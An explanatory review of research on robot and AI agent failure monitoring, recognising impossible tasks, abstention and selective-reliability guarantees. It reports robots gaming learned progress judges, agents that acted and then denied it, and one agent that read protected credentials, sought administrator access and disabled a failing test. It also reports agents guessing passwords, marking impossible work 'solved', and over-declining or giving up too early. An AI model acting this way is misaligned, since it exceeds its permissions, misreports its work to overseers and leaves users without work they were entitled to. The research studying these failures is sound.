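A judge's mistakes do more damage when a robot trains on its scores. If failed attempts earn high scores, the robot can learn to look successful without completing the task, as language-model agents can when their graders see only a report of the work.

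In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had robots learn 40 tasks from scratch, mostly in simulation, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks when GPT-5 supplied the reward and on five when Gemini did. In most failures under these judges, the robots found behavior that raised the estimated progress without completing the task. The judges could miss a brief event, misread a partly hidden object, or give credit because an object was close to its goal.

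Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1, a judge that enabled robots to reach the same standard on 24 tasks. The model compares recent video frames, describes what changed and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. Its training included videos of things going wrong. To make these, the researchers inserted random movements into good simulated demonstrations and played short segments of real videos backward so that progress visibly fell.

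Robots exploited errors much more often in a version of SOLE-R1 trained almost entirely on good demonstrations. This supports the concern raised by REMORA, whose training data contained no failed runs. SOLE-R1 itself failed on 16 of the 40 tasks, more often because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from than because robots exploited them. Flat or noisy rewards waste training time but don't teach the robot to fake success.

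### How SAFE raises an alarm during a run

A large vision-language model can be too slow to monitor a moving robot arm. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model took 2.3 seconds per judgment. A small detector that read the activations of the robot's vision-language-action model took about a millisecond and had a higher balanced accuracy, 0.84 compared with 0.71.

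SAFE is a detector of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Researchers record a VLA attempting many tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. They don't mark when a failure began.
2. Each time the VLA plans its next movements, SAFE reads the activations in its final layer, just before the VLA converts them into actions.
3. A small neural network turns these activations into a failure score. One version gives each moment a score between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. The other carries a memory of earlier moments and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. Training pushes scores up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones.
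4. SAFE sounds an alarm if the score crosses a threshold that changes over time.

The threshold has to change because a running total can grow even when nothing is wrong. At time *t*, it is

*μ*ₜ + *h*ₜ,

where *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful runs at that time and *h*ₜ is a margin. Together, the thresholds form a *time-varying conformal band*. To set the margin, one can take successful runs held out from training and find how far each one rises above the average, relative to the normal variation at that moment.

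Suppose successful runs average a score of 2 at step 10, with normal variation of 0.5, and a score of 10 at step 50, with normal variation of 2. If 90% of the held-out runs never rise more than twice the normal variation above the average, the threshold is 3 at step 10 and 14 at step 50. A score of 5 would set off the alarm at step 10 but not at step 50. As with a constant threshold, each run counts only once, based on its largest excess, so the 10% limit applies to the whole run.

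On simulated tasks not used in training, the two versions of SAFE averaged AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 across four combinations of VLA and benchmark. The best alternative, which compared activations with stored examples, scored 0.74. Token probabilities scored at most 0.62 on the two combinations where they were available. The results suggest that failures on different tasks produce similar patterns in a VLA's activations. In one example, a robot missed its grasp but went on to make the placing movement, and its failure score crossed the threshold.

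SAFE probably needs to train on more than a few tasks to work well on new ones. In the original tests with OpenVLA, another VLA, it trained on seven tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark and had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 on the other three. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, trained it on only three of the ten tasks, and its AUROC on the other seven was 0.55 to 0.57. The two studies used different recordings, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole difference.

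### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE's labels are misleading for part of a typical failed run. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and drop it only when placing it in a bowl, but training treats the grasp as part of the failure. This can make the alarm sound too early or too late.

Park and colleagues reduce this problem without anyone having to mark when failures began. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, trains a detector to make its highest score in a failed run exceed its highest score in a successful one. It then assumes the failure probably began where the failed run's score rose most sharply. It trains the detector to give higher scores on average after that point than before it. On a real robot, its balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 0.91 for one set and 0.97 for another, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for the better version of SAFE.

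FailureSpot uses human labels for only a few runs. It first trains a detector on warning signs in the robot's movements, such as freezing, swinging widely or changing plans abruptly. People then mark when the failure happens in the runs the detector is least sure about, up to 15% of the runs on the training tasks. If a robot goes off course and recovers, only the period before its recovery counts as failure. FailureSpot therefore estimates whether something is wrong now, rather than whether the run will eventually fail.

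### Monitoring without examples of failure

Collecting failed runs can be expensive and dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking two signals. One is how far the VLA's activations are from those in its training data. The other is how much consecutive action chunks differ on the same future movements. If a robot plans to move left and a moment later plans to move right, it may have lost track of what it is doing. The method raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold.

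Disagreement between plans reveals erratic movement, while unusual activations can reveal a robot that keeps repeating the same failed action. Both signals may miss a robot that confidently stops too soon or ignores its instruction. Checking both adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents *progress probes*, which also learn from successful runs alone. A linear probe uses the VLA's activations to estimate what share of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with the share that would normally remain at that time and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind. For example, if successful runs take 40 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind.

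| Method | Training data | Accuracy | Timing of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs | AUROC of 0.77–0.78 on unseen simulated tasks | 53% or 75% of the way through failed runs, depending on the version |
| Hide-and-Seek | Successful and failed runs | Balanced accuracy of 0.83 (OpenVLA) and 0.89 (π0) on unseen simulated tasks | Close to the labeled start of failure |
| FailureSpot | Warning signs in movements, plus human labels for a few runs | AUROC for single moments of 0.91 (π0) and 0.67 (OpenVLA) on unseen simulated tasks | Before the labeled start of failure, on average, at its most accurate threshold |
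| VLA-FAIL | The VLA's own training data and calibration runs | Average precision-recall area of 0.94 (X-VLA) and 0.77 (π0.5) on six real tasks | Average detection-time score of 0.19 and 0.31 (0 is immediate, 1 is the end of the run) |
| Progress probes | Successful runs | AUROC of 0.91 for whole runs and 0.79 for single moments in simulation | 60% of the way through failed runs |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different robots, tasks and measures. For example, VLA-FAIL's area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common failures are. Its detection-time score averages over many thresholds and treats a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. FailureSpot's average can also hide individual alarms that come too early or too late. FailureSpot scored much higher than SAFE for π0 (0.91 compared with 0.77) but slightly lower for OpenVLA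 (0.67 compared with 0.68).

The timing figures for SAFE come from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who tested it on the same simulated runs as their progress probes. On unseen tasks, the probes matched the better version of SAFE at telling failed runs from successful ones (AUROC 0.90). SAFE was better at identifying the moments of failure (0.87 compared with 0.79), but it had also trained on 300 failed runs.

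The probes' success at judging whole runs may be partly due to elapsed time, since failed runs can continue to the time limit. If successful runs take 40 seconds on average and a failed run lasts 80, the robot will appear far behind by the end even if the probe wrongly estimates that no work remains. Results from earlier in the run are therefore more informative. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the probes detected 19% of failures by the halfway point, 54% by three quarters of the way through and 64% by the end.

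On real robots, the probes' accuracy varied widely between tasks. Their AUROC on single moments was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a failure might affect only a small part of the image. The average over the six tasks was 0.72, although the paper gives it as 0.78.

### When the false-alarm guarantee fails

Conformal guarantees hold only when new runs resemble the calibration runs. SAFE is calibrated on familiar tasks but meant to monitor unfamiliar ones, so its guarantee doesn't strictly cover its main use. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitors often missed their false-alarm targets in the same situation.

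A change in the environment can have the same effect even if the task stays the same. Navasardyan and colleagues note that detectors based on a VLA's activations lose accuracy when there is clutter, different lighting, a new object or a reworded instruction. In the earlier example, suppose new lighting raises every failure score by 2. An average successful run would then score 4 at step 10, above the threshold of 3, and set off a false alarm. If the lighting instead lowered every score by 2, the monitor would raise few false alarms but miss many failures.

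A time-varying threshold can also penalize a robot for working at an unusual speed, because it compares runs by elapsed time. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because successful runs on one of their drawer tasks varied greatly in length. They also warn that VLA-FAIL offers no formal guarantee of safety and should not be the only protection for people near a robot.

Researchers are trying to make monitors more robust to such changes. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a method called SAFECAST that recovers some of the lost accuracy by training on deliberately altered scenes, and another called Foresight that adapts the threshold. A simpler precaution is to collect new successful runs after moving the robot and recalibrate on them, though this doesn't help on the first run in a new place.

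### Asking for help before acting

A robot can avoid some failures by asking a question before it moves. KnowNo, a 2023 system, had a language model propose several possible next steps and used conformal calibration to decide which were plausible. If only one remained, the robot carried it out. If several remained, it asked a person to choose. For example, a robot told to bring "the mug" might see two mugs and ask which one the person wanted.

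A robot that asked about every doubt would be much less useful. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that the decision to ask should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. A robot might reasonably try an uncertain grasp that it can repeat, but ask before an equally uncertain action that could break something.

Current models often act without asking. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave models 6,069 instructions paired with images of real scenes. Each instruction was ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption, such as a request to turn off a monitor that was already off. The right response was always to ask for clarification or decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, but only 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model designed to plan for robots, did so 16.5% of the time.

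The models noticed missing objects much more often than ambiguous instructions. On average, they held back in 41.3% of cases where the requested object was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where several objects fit the description. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's most common error was arbitrarily choosing one of several possible targets. More reasoning made the model less likely to hold back, perhaps because it found more ways to justify a plan.

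Much of this behavior depends on the prompt. In a test on 1,000 of the instructions, Yeke and colleagues told the models when to hold back and gave them examples. The rate at which the models held back rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But a model that refused every instruction would have scored 100%, because the benchmark contained no instructions that a robot should simply carry out. The test therefore can't show whether the new prompt helped the models recognize problems or only made them more reluctant to act.

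## Do agents recognise tasks they cannot complete?

An agent asked to pay an invoice might have no payment tool, or it might find that the invoice gives no amount, has already been paid, or exceeds the agent's spending limit. It should hold back in each case, but what it should do next differs. In tests, agents often went ahead anyway, even when the obstacle appeared in their own tool results. Some also abandoned work they could have finished.

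| Reason not to proceed | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The agent has no way to make payments | Say what is missing, and do only the parts that don't need it |
| Missing information | The invoice gives no amount | Look for the amount, then ask |
| False premise | Someone has already paid the invoice | Check, report this and change nothing |
| Forbidden action | The sum exceeds the agent's spending limit | Ask someone with the authority to approve it, and don't look for a way around the limit |
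| Task beyond the agent's skill | The agent keeps misreading a handwritten invoice | Report what it tried and pass the task to a person or a stronger agent |

An agent can discover a missing tool or a spending limit by checking. A lack of skill is harder to detect because it produces no error message, so the agent has to estimate its chance of success. Some obstacles are temporary. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested agents on faults that disappear after one or two failed calls, where the right response is to try again.

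### Removing the tool a task depends on

Removing a tool doesn't always make a task impossible, because an agent may find another route. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 complete tasks from four benchmarks, each with a fixed set of tools. For each task, they then removed the tools that every successful run had used. If the three models found a flight in different ways but all paid for it with the same tool, they would remove the payment tool. Two people checked 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those they checked were impossible.

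The instructions told each model to judge whether a task was feasible before starting, and to reply "STOP" if it wasn't. On average, the nine models tested still went ahead with about 49% of the impossible tasks. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Feasible tasks completed | Impossible tasks continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
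| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B stopped most reliably on impossible tasks, but they also completed the fewest feasible tasks of the nine models. They may have wrongly declined some feasible tasks. The share of impossible tasks that a model continues doesn't measure this error, since a model that always replied "STOP" would get a perfect score of 0%.

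Models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they carried on as when they stopped. GPT-5.5 averaged 6,000 tokens when it carried on and 1,300 when it stopped. These averages come from different tasks, so part of the gap may arise because missing tools are harder to spot in longer tasks.

Cheng and colleagues checked by hand 100 cases in which a model had carried on with an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model answered without calling any of the required tools. They describe these answers as correct and suggest that models had memorized them from public benchmarks. But for each model, their count of correct answers equals the number of impossible tasks it continued, so the count probably includes wrong answers too.

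Models stopped far more often when the work was divided between two of them, with one planning the task and identifying the tools it needed and the other executing the plan. Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed, the pair continued with 2.6%. Listing the required tools first probably makes it easier to notice that one is missing, although a planner that stopped too readily would also do well on this measure.

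### Why tests need pairs of tasks

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks are paired to catch agents that decline everything, and the two in each pair differ by a single change that makes one of them wrong to carry out. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a draft policy is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. In the task it should decline, the file gives the year as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

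An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the task it should do and declines the other or asks for clarification about it. Doing everything or declining everything therefore scores zero. An agent that ignored the content and acted at random with probability *p* would get both tasks right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined.

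Models with similar scores could behave very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% of pairs right, almost the same as Gemini, but it was the only model that declined correctly more often (79.0%) than it acted correctly (76.5%). Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and declined correctly 65.4% of the time. A company that cares more about avoiding unwanted actions than avoiding unnecessary questions would prefer Opus.

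The reason for declining mattered a great deal. The table averages the results over all 17 models.

| Reason to decline | Pairs with both tasks right |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a necessary tool | 67% |
| A necessary tool fails during the run | 56% |
| A risk emerges during the run | 55% |
| The request leaves out a necessary detail | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | 39% |
| The action has high stakes | 36% |
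| The requirements contradict each other | 33% |
| The evidence found during the run conflicts | 28% |

A missing or broken tool gives the agent a clear signal. A contradiction is easier to overlook because each statement seems fine by itself, and the agent notices the problem only if it compares them.

Failures to decline also differed in how much harm they could do. In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it did the task without objecting. In another 17.8%, it took no forbidden action but didn't clearly tell the user that it was declining. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for a required check was missing, but made $500 transfers anyway.

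### Fixing bugs that no longer exist

Bug reports often go out of date because someone has already fixed the problem. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 such reports, along with code that already contained the fix. The agents should have changed nothing except, perhaps, tests and documentation. They changed other code in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Many never tried to reproduce the bug, and some edited the code even after finding that the bug was gone.

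The wording of the instructions had a large effect. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases when given only the bug report. Adding an instruction to reproduce the bug before fixing it lowered this to 47.5%. Also adding permission to leave the code unchanged if there was nothing to fix raised it to 88.5%, with no loss of success on real bugs.

But permission to do nothing made agents worse at handling half-fixed bugs. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 cases in which a weaker model had tried to fix the bug and failed. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. When the instructions also permitted them to do nothing, these rates rose to 81% and 94%. The agents may have trusted the earlier fix without testing it thoroughly. The permission seems to have made them less willing to edit, without making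 them much better at telling working code from broken code.

### Carrying on after seeing the obstacle

Many obstacles appear only after the agent has started work. Liu and colleagues included tasks like this, and in 74% of the cases where an agent failed to decline one, a tool result had already shown it the problem.

Chen and colleagues studied this delay by adding 12 kinds of fault to 102 software repair tasks and recording more than 19,000 runs by eight models. For each lasting fault, they specified which observations were enough to identify it. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix code in a folder it had no permission to change. By its fifth step, it had seen that the administrator owned the folder, and the system had refused both its edit and its attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept trying to edit the code, tried to gain administrator access and read protected credentials,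 and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

In 98.6% of the runs where only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents gathered enough evidence to know they were stuck, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and in 34% of runs they used all 80 steps. The two GPT-5.6 models never used all 80, while Kimi K2.5 did in more than 70% of its runs. Agents made forbidden requests, such as guessing passwords, in about 4% of runs. Every such request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had gathered this evidence.

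An agent may have evidence that a task is impossible but fail to draw that conclusion. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, examined whether models can also recognize an impossible task but fail to act on it. They gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as finding the stresses in a steel beam under a load that would make it collapse. Claude Opus 5 calculated the physical limits accurately in all ten separate test questions, but it rejected only 1 of 20 overloaded beams. In one answer, it wrote that the load exceeded the limit, then gave a result anyway and marked the problem "solved".

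Yang and Wang then asked Opus 5 about 80 new designs. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it judged all of them correctly, although it had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for full answers. This model's main problem was failing to act on a judgment it could make correctly. A developer could therefore ask about feasibility separately before requesting the work.

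Some newer models did much better even in full answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones, even though some of the impossible designs were only 0.01% past the limit. GPT-6 Astra missed only one impossible design. But these were single questions with the relevant numbers in the prompt. The same models may do worse when they are hours into a job and have to notice the obstacle among many other results.

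### Giving up too early

Agents have seldom declared a feasible task impossible when the problem was well defined. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents made this mistake in only 1 of 1,440 runs on solvable planning tasks. In 360 runs on unsolvable tasks, the same agents, some built on older models such as GPT-4o, recognized that the task was unsolvable only 32 times. But some models err toward caution. GPT-6-Luna, one of the models in Yang and Wang's test, rejected 18 of 38 designs that were possible.

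Letting agents hand over a task or ask for clarification can make them give up too soon. Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing a task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. This reduced the share of blocked runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. But in ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, the agent handed over the task without changing any code. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. *Drift-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that worked around an empty search result when it could not ask for clarification. When it could ask, it gave up at the same point without doing so.

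Open-ended research provides more examples of agents giving up, but they don't show how often this happens. Rates are hard to measure in research because nobody knows whether an abandoned idea would have worked. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *AGON* that their automated research system could drop an idea after one negative result, although first experiments often fail because of a bug. After several failures, it sometimes declared a project ready to write up with key experiments unfinished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that stopped after four turns with only a hypothesis, although it could have carried out the whole task. An agent in *SciExplore* (2026) concluded that no evidence existed after seeing one page of search results.

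Security puzzles with known solutions make measurement easier. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint test by national AI safety institutes, compared two unnamed open models on two sets of such puzzles. One model gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. The other gave up in fewer than 10%, but often repeated the same actions until it ran out of tokens.

The first model could probably have solved some of the puzzles it abandoned, since it solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set on some attempts and failed them on others. Still, persistence alone might not have helped. When asked to reason step by step, this model gave up less often, in about 30 to 33% of its failed runs, but its success rate did not rise. The more persistent model reached its token limit in 81% of its failed runs on the harder set, and doubling the limit barely increased the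 number of puzzles it solved.

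## How reliable does an agent become if it takes only the tasks it expects to complete?

An agent that declines some tasks misses some successes, but it can be more reliable on the tasks it accepts. Two numbers describe this tradeoff. *Coverage* is the share of tasks the agent accepts, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those tasks.

Agent B in the opening example gave half of its 100 runs a 90% chance of success and the other half 10%. If we accept all its runs, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 50%. If we accept only the runs rated 90%, coverage falls to 50% and risk falls to 10%. The *risk–coverage curve* plots the risk at every level of coverage. For Agent B, risk stays at 10% until coverage reaches 50%, then rises as we add the runs rated 10%, reaching about 37% at 75% coverage. Agents A and C gave every run the same rating, so their curves are flat at 50%.

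The curve depends only on how an agent ranks its runs. Agent D, which rated its runs 95% and 85% where Agent B rated them 90% and 10%, has the same curve as B. But suppose an engineer decides in advance to accept every run rated 80% or higher. With Agent B, 90% of the accepted runs succeed, while with Agent D the engineer accepts every run and half of them fail. A threshold based on the stated numbers works only if they are calibrated. Otherwise, the engineer has to choose the threshold from past results.

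### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a system should decline to answer. Let a failure cost 1 and declining cost *λ*. Accepting a task with success probability *p* costs 1 − *p* on average, so accepting is cheaper when

1 − *p* < *λ*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *λ*.

Applying this rule to every task gives the lowest total expected loss if each decision affects no other task. Chow's rule was for classifiers, which assign labels. Lin and colleagues describe a version for agents in which *p* is the probability that the run succeeds. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a general form for mistakes with different losses, in which a system declines if even its best answer has a higher expected loss than declining.

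Suppose a bad patch costs $100 and declining a bug costs $20. The engineer should then accept only patches with more than an 80% chance of working. Over Agent B's 100 runs, an engineer following this rule accepts 50 patches, at a total cost of $1,500 ($500 for five failures and $1,000 for 50 declined bugs). Accepting everything costs $5,000 and declining everything costs $2,000. With Agent D's numbers, the engineer following the rule accepts everything and loses more money than if they hadn't used the agent.

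The probability estimates only need to be on the correct side of the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 80%, confusing 88% with 96% doesn't change the decision. But large errors matter. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work in which Chow's rule performed poorly because the probability estimates were badly off.

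People often can't say in advance how bad a failure would be. El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 framework therefore compares systems over the whole risk–coverage curve. A common summary is the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC), the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The AURC is 0.50 for Agents A and C and 0.22 for B and D. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.15, because half the runs fail and high coverage must include some failures.

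### How good the ranking has to be

A success rate of 90% may be acceptable when a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when its output takes effect without review, so a company might demand 95% or 99% success.

The difficulty of meeting such a demand can be calculated from the odds of success, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds among accepted tasks equal the odds among all tasks multiplied by

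(share of successes accepted) / (share of failures accepted).

Suppose an agent would succeed on 70% of all tasks, which is odds of 2.3 to 1. To succeed on 95% of the tasks it accepts, which is odds of 19 to 1, it has to accept the tasks it would complete at about eight times the rate of the tasks it would fail. To reach 99%, that ratio has to be about 42.

The table shows how much coverage would survive if confidence scores for successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width.

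| AUROC | Coverage at 95% success | Coverage at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Less than 0.1% | Practically none |
| 0.80 | 18% | Less than 1% |
| 0.90 | 49% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 63% | 38% |

An agent that ranked tasks perfectly by how likely it was to complete them could attempt 74% of them and succeed on 95% of those. Many of the agents described earlier had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.70, so by this calculation they would have to decline almost every task to reach the same success rate.

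Real scores can do better or worse than the bell curves imply, because meeting a strict target depends on the few tasks ranked highest. Agent B has an AUROC of 0.90 but can't exceed 90% success, because it can't distinguish among the runs in its better half. An agent with a lower AUROC might have a small group of tasks that it almost never fails.

On ordinary questions, ranking answers better by confidence can let a model answer far more questions at the same error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) ranked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to the science questions in ARC-Challenge. With a score based on average token probability, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions while keeping its error rate to 10%. When the model checked its own answers, it could answer 46.3%. When it had to answer 80% of the questions, the same change reduced the error rate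 only from 36.9% to 27.1%. The gains were much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Selective agents in practice

A weak agent can succeed more often by declining tasks and still be unreliable. Hathidara's untrained ALFWorld agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts. On the half of tasks where its early confidence was highest, it succeeded 36% of the time, close to the 40% that a perfect choice of tasks would give. On the most confident quarter, it succeeded 56% of the time. The calibration training described earlier didn't improve the result for the top half. Even a perfect ranking could give 95% success on only about a fifth of the tasks, because the agent succeeded so rarely.

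*Abstain and Validate* (2025) tested a similar policy on an agent that repairs software bugs, most of which it had less than a 15% chance of fixing. At the chosen threshold, the agent could fix 44% of the bugs the policy accepted (a precision of 0.44), but the policy turned away 59% of the bugs the agent could fix (a recall of 0.41). The policy saves reviewers from reading many patches that don't work.

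*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls such missed successes "lost value". Using one of its methods, 11 models declined an average of 11.3% of questions, but the share they answered wrongly fell by only 4.0 percentage points. The models would therefore probably have answered most of the declined questions correctly.

### READY: qualifying an agent for a job

Companies seldom throw away declined work. They give it to someone else, so what matters to them is the reliability of the agent and the reviewers together. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a procedure for deciding whether an agent qualifies for a particular job at a required reliability. If the agent handles a share *c* of cases and gets a share *a* of those right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the rest right, overall reliability is

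*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the relevant tests, apply the clinical standard, choose one of four verdicts and state its confidence. READY accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of those cases right, but didn't test this assumption.

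READY uses half the cases to find the threshold that needs the least review, then tests that same threshold on the other half. An agent qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability meets the target, which was 76% in the main comparison. The first three results columns below come from the first half of the cases and the last two from the second.

| Model | Correct without review | AUROC | Correct on most confident half | Sent to review | Qualified at 76% |
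|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 83.1% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% | 39.2% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 82.8% | 10.9% | No |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% | 61.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% | 100% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Accuracy and AUROC were nearly unrelated across the 16 agents (a correlation of −0.12), so a ranking by accuracy would not have shown this difference.

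GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower bound was only 72.5%. Gemini's stated confidence took only five values, which left few thresholds to choose from, and none of them met the target without full review. Qwen had the best AUROC of all 16 agents, but its threshold led to extra review because it gave 87.4% reliability, far more than required.

Much of the reliability came from the assumed reviewers. If Sonnet 5 had sent the same share of cases to review at random, overall reliability would have been about 78%, compared with the 85.6% measured. For GPT-5.4, random selection would have given about 80%, compared with 82.8%, so using its confidence to choose cases for review added only about 3 points. No agent reached 90% success on the cases it kept at any observed level of coverage. This fits the earlier calculation, since all the AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.71.

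Chatrath and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of success, which required a correct verdict reached without a disqualifying error. The share of cases sent to review, averaged over a range of reliability targets, rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. Whether an agent qualifies can therefore depend on what the company counts as a success.

### Guarantees for accepted tasks

Past runs can also support a guarantee that limits selective risk, the share of accepted runs that fail. The conformal alarms described earlier limit false alarms instead.

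The usual method counts the failures among past runs that scored above a candidate threshold, then calculates the highest true failure rate that could plausibly have produced so few. If this upper limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is below the target, the threshold passes. The method picks the passing threshold that accepts the most tasks. With 95% confidence and a single threshold fixed in advance, guaranteeing a failure rate below 10% requires at least 29 accepted runs without a failure. A 5% limit requires 59, and a 1% limit requires 299. Testing many thresholds requires more data, because one of them may pass by luck.

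The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that future tasks resemble past ones. Agent tests often violate the first assumption because they run each task several times, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with models that judge finished runs. On one set of web tasks, the standard method certified that a judge could automatically reject 98% of runs, with at most 20% of those rejections being mistakes. When the researchers resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the samples, although the method was meant to keep that share to 5% or less. Only 16% of the runs in that set had succeeded, so even rejecting every run would usually have kept the error rate within the 20% limit.

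An alternative, TaskBoot, repeatedly draws a random set of tasks, each with all its attempts, and checks that the error rate stays below the limit in nearly every set. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, its guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials. The guarantee is approximate, but methods with exact guarantees certified nothing on any of the seven real datasets.

With TaskBoot and a 10% error limit, a small trained judge could automatically reject 30% of customer service runs and 59% of runs on live websites. Gan and colleagues could rarely certify the judge to accept successful runs automatically, which a company needs before it lets an agent work unattended. One likely reason is that most runs in every dataset had failed, so failures were easier to identify with confidence. Rescaling the judge's scores can't increase the share of runs it is certified to decide, because that share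 depends only on the order of the scores.

A guarantee also covers only the kind of error it measures. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) shows that when acceptance depends only on a score for the final answer, limiting visible errors in the answer doesn't limit failures in the searches and tool calls behind it. For example, an agent might give the correct refund amount after opening another customer's private record. *CORA* (2026) instead limits the rate of harmful actions among those a phone-operating agent executes.

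### Costs that the curve leaves out

In Chow's rule, the cost of declining is fixed, but for an agent it changes during the run. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new system, and failure costs $100. Declining at the start costs $20, so the agent should accept only if its chance of success is above 80%. Halfway through, the records are split between two systems, and stopping costs $60 because someone has to repair them. The threshold is now 40%, so the agent should continue at some odds that would have justified declining at the start. Partial work can also lower the cost of stopping. For example, an agent that has reproduced a bug leaves a useful starting point. Lin and colleagues note that declining can save the most before an agent takes an irreversible step, which is also when there is the least evidence for estimating its chance of success.

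Tasks can change once people start using the agent, since they may give it harder work if it does well. The agent with an AUROC of 0.90 achieved 95% success at 49% coverage when its success rate over all tasks was 70%. If that rate falls to 50%, the same threshold gives only 89% success, even if the agent's confidence separates successes from failures as well as before. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require new runs and a new qualification whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of tasks changes materially.

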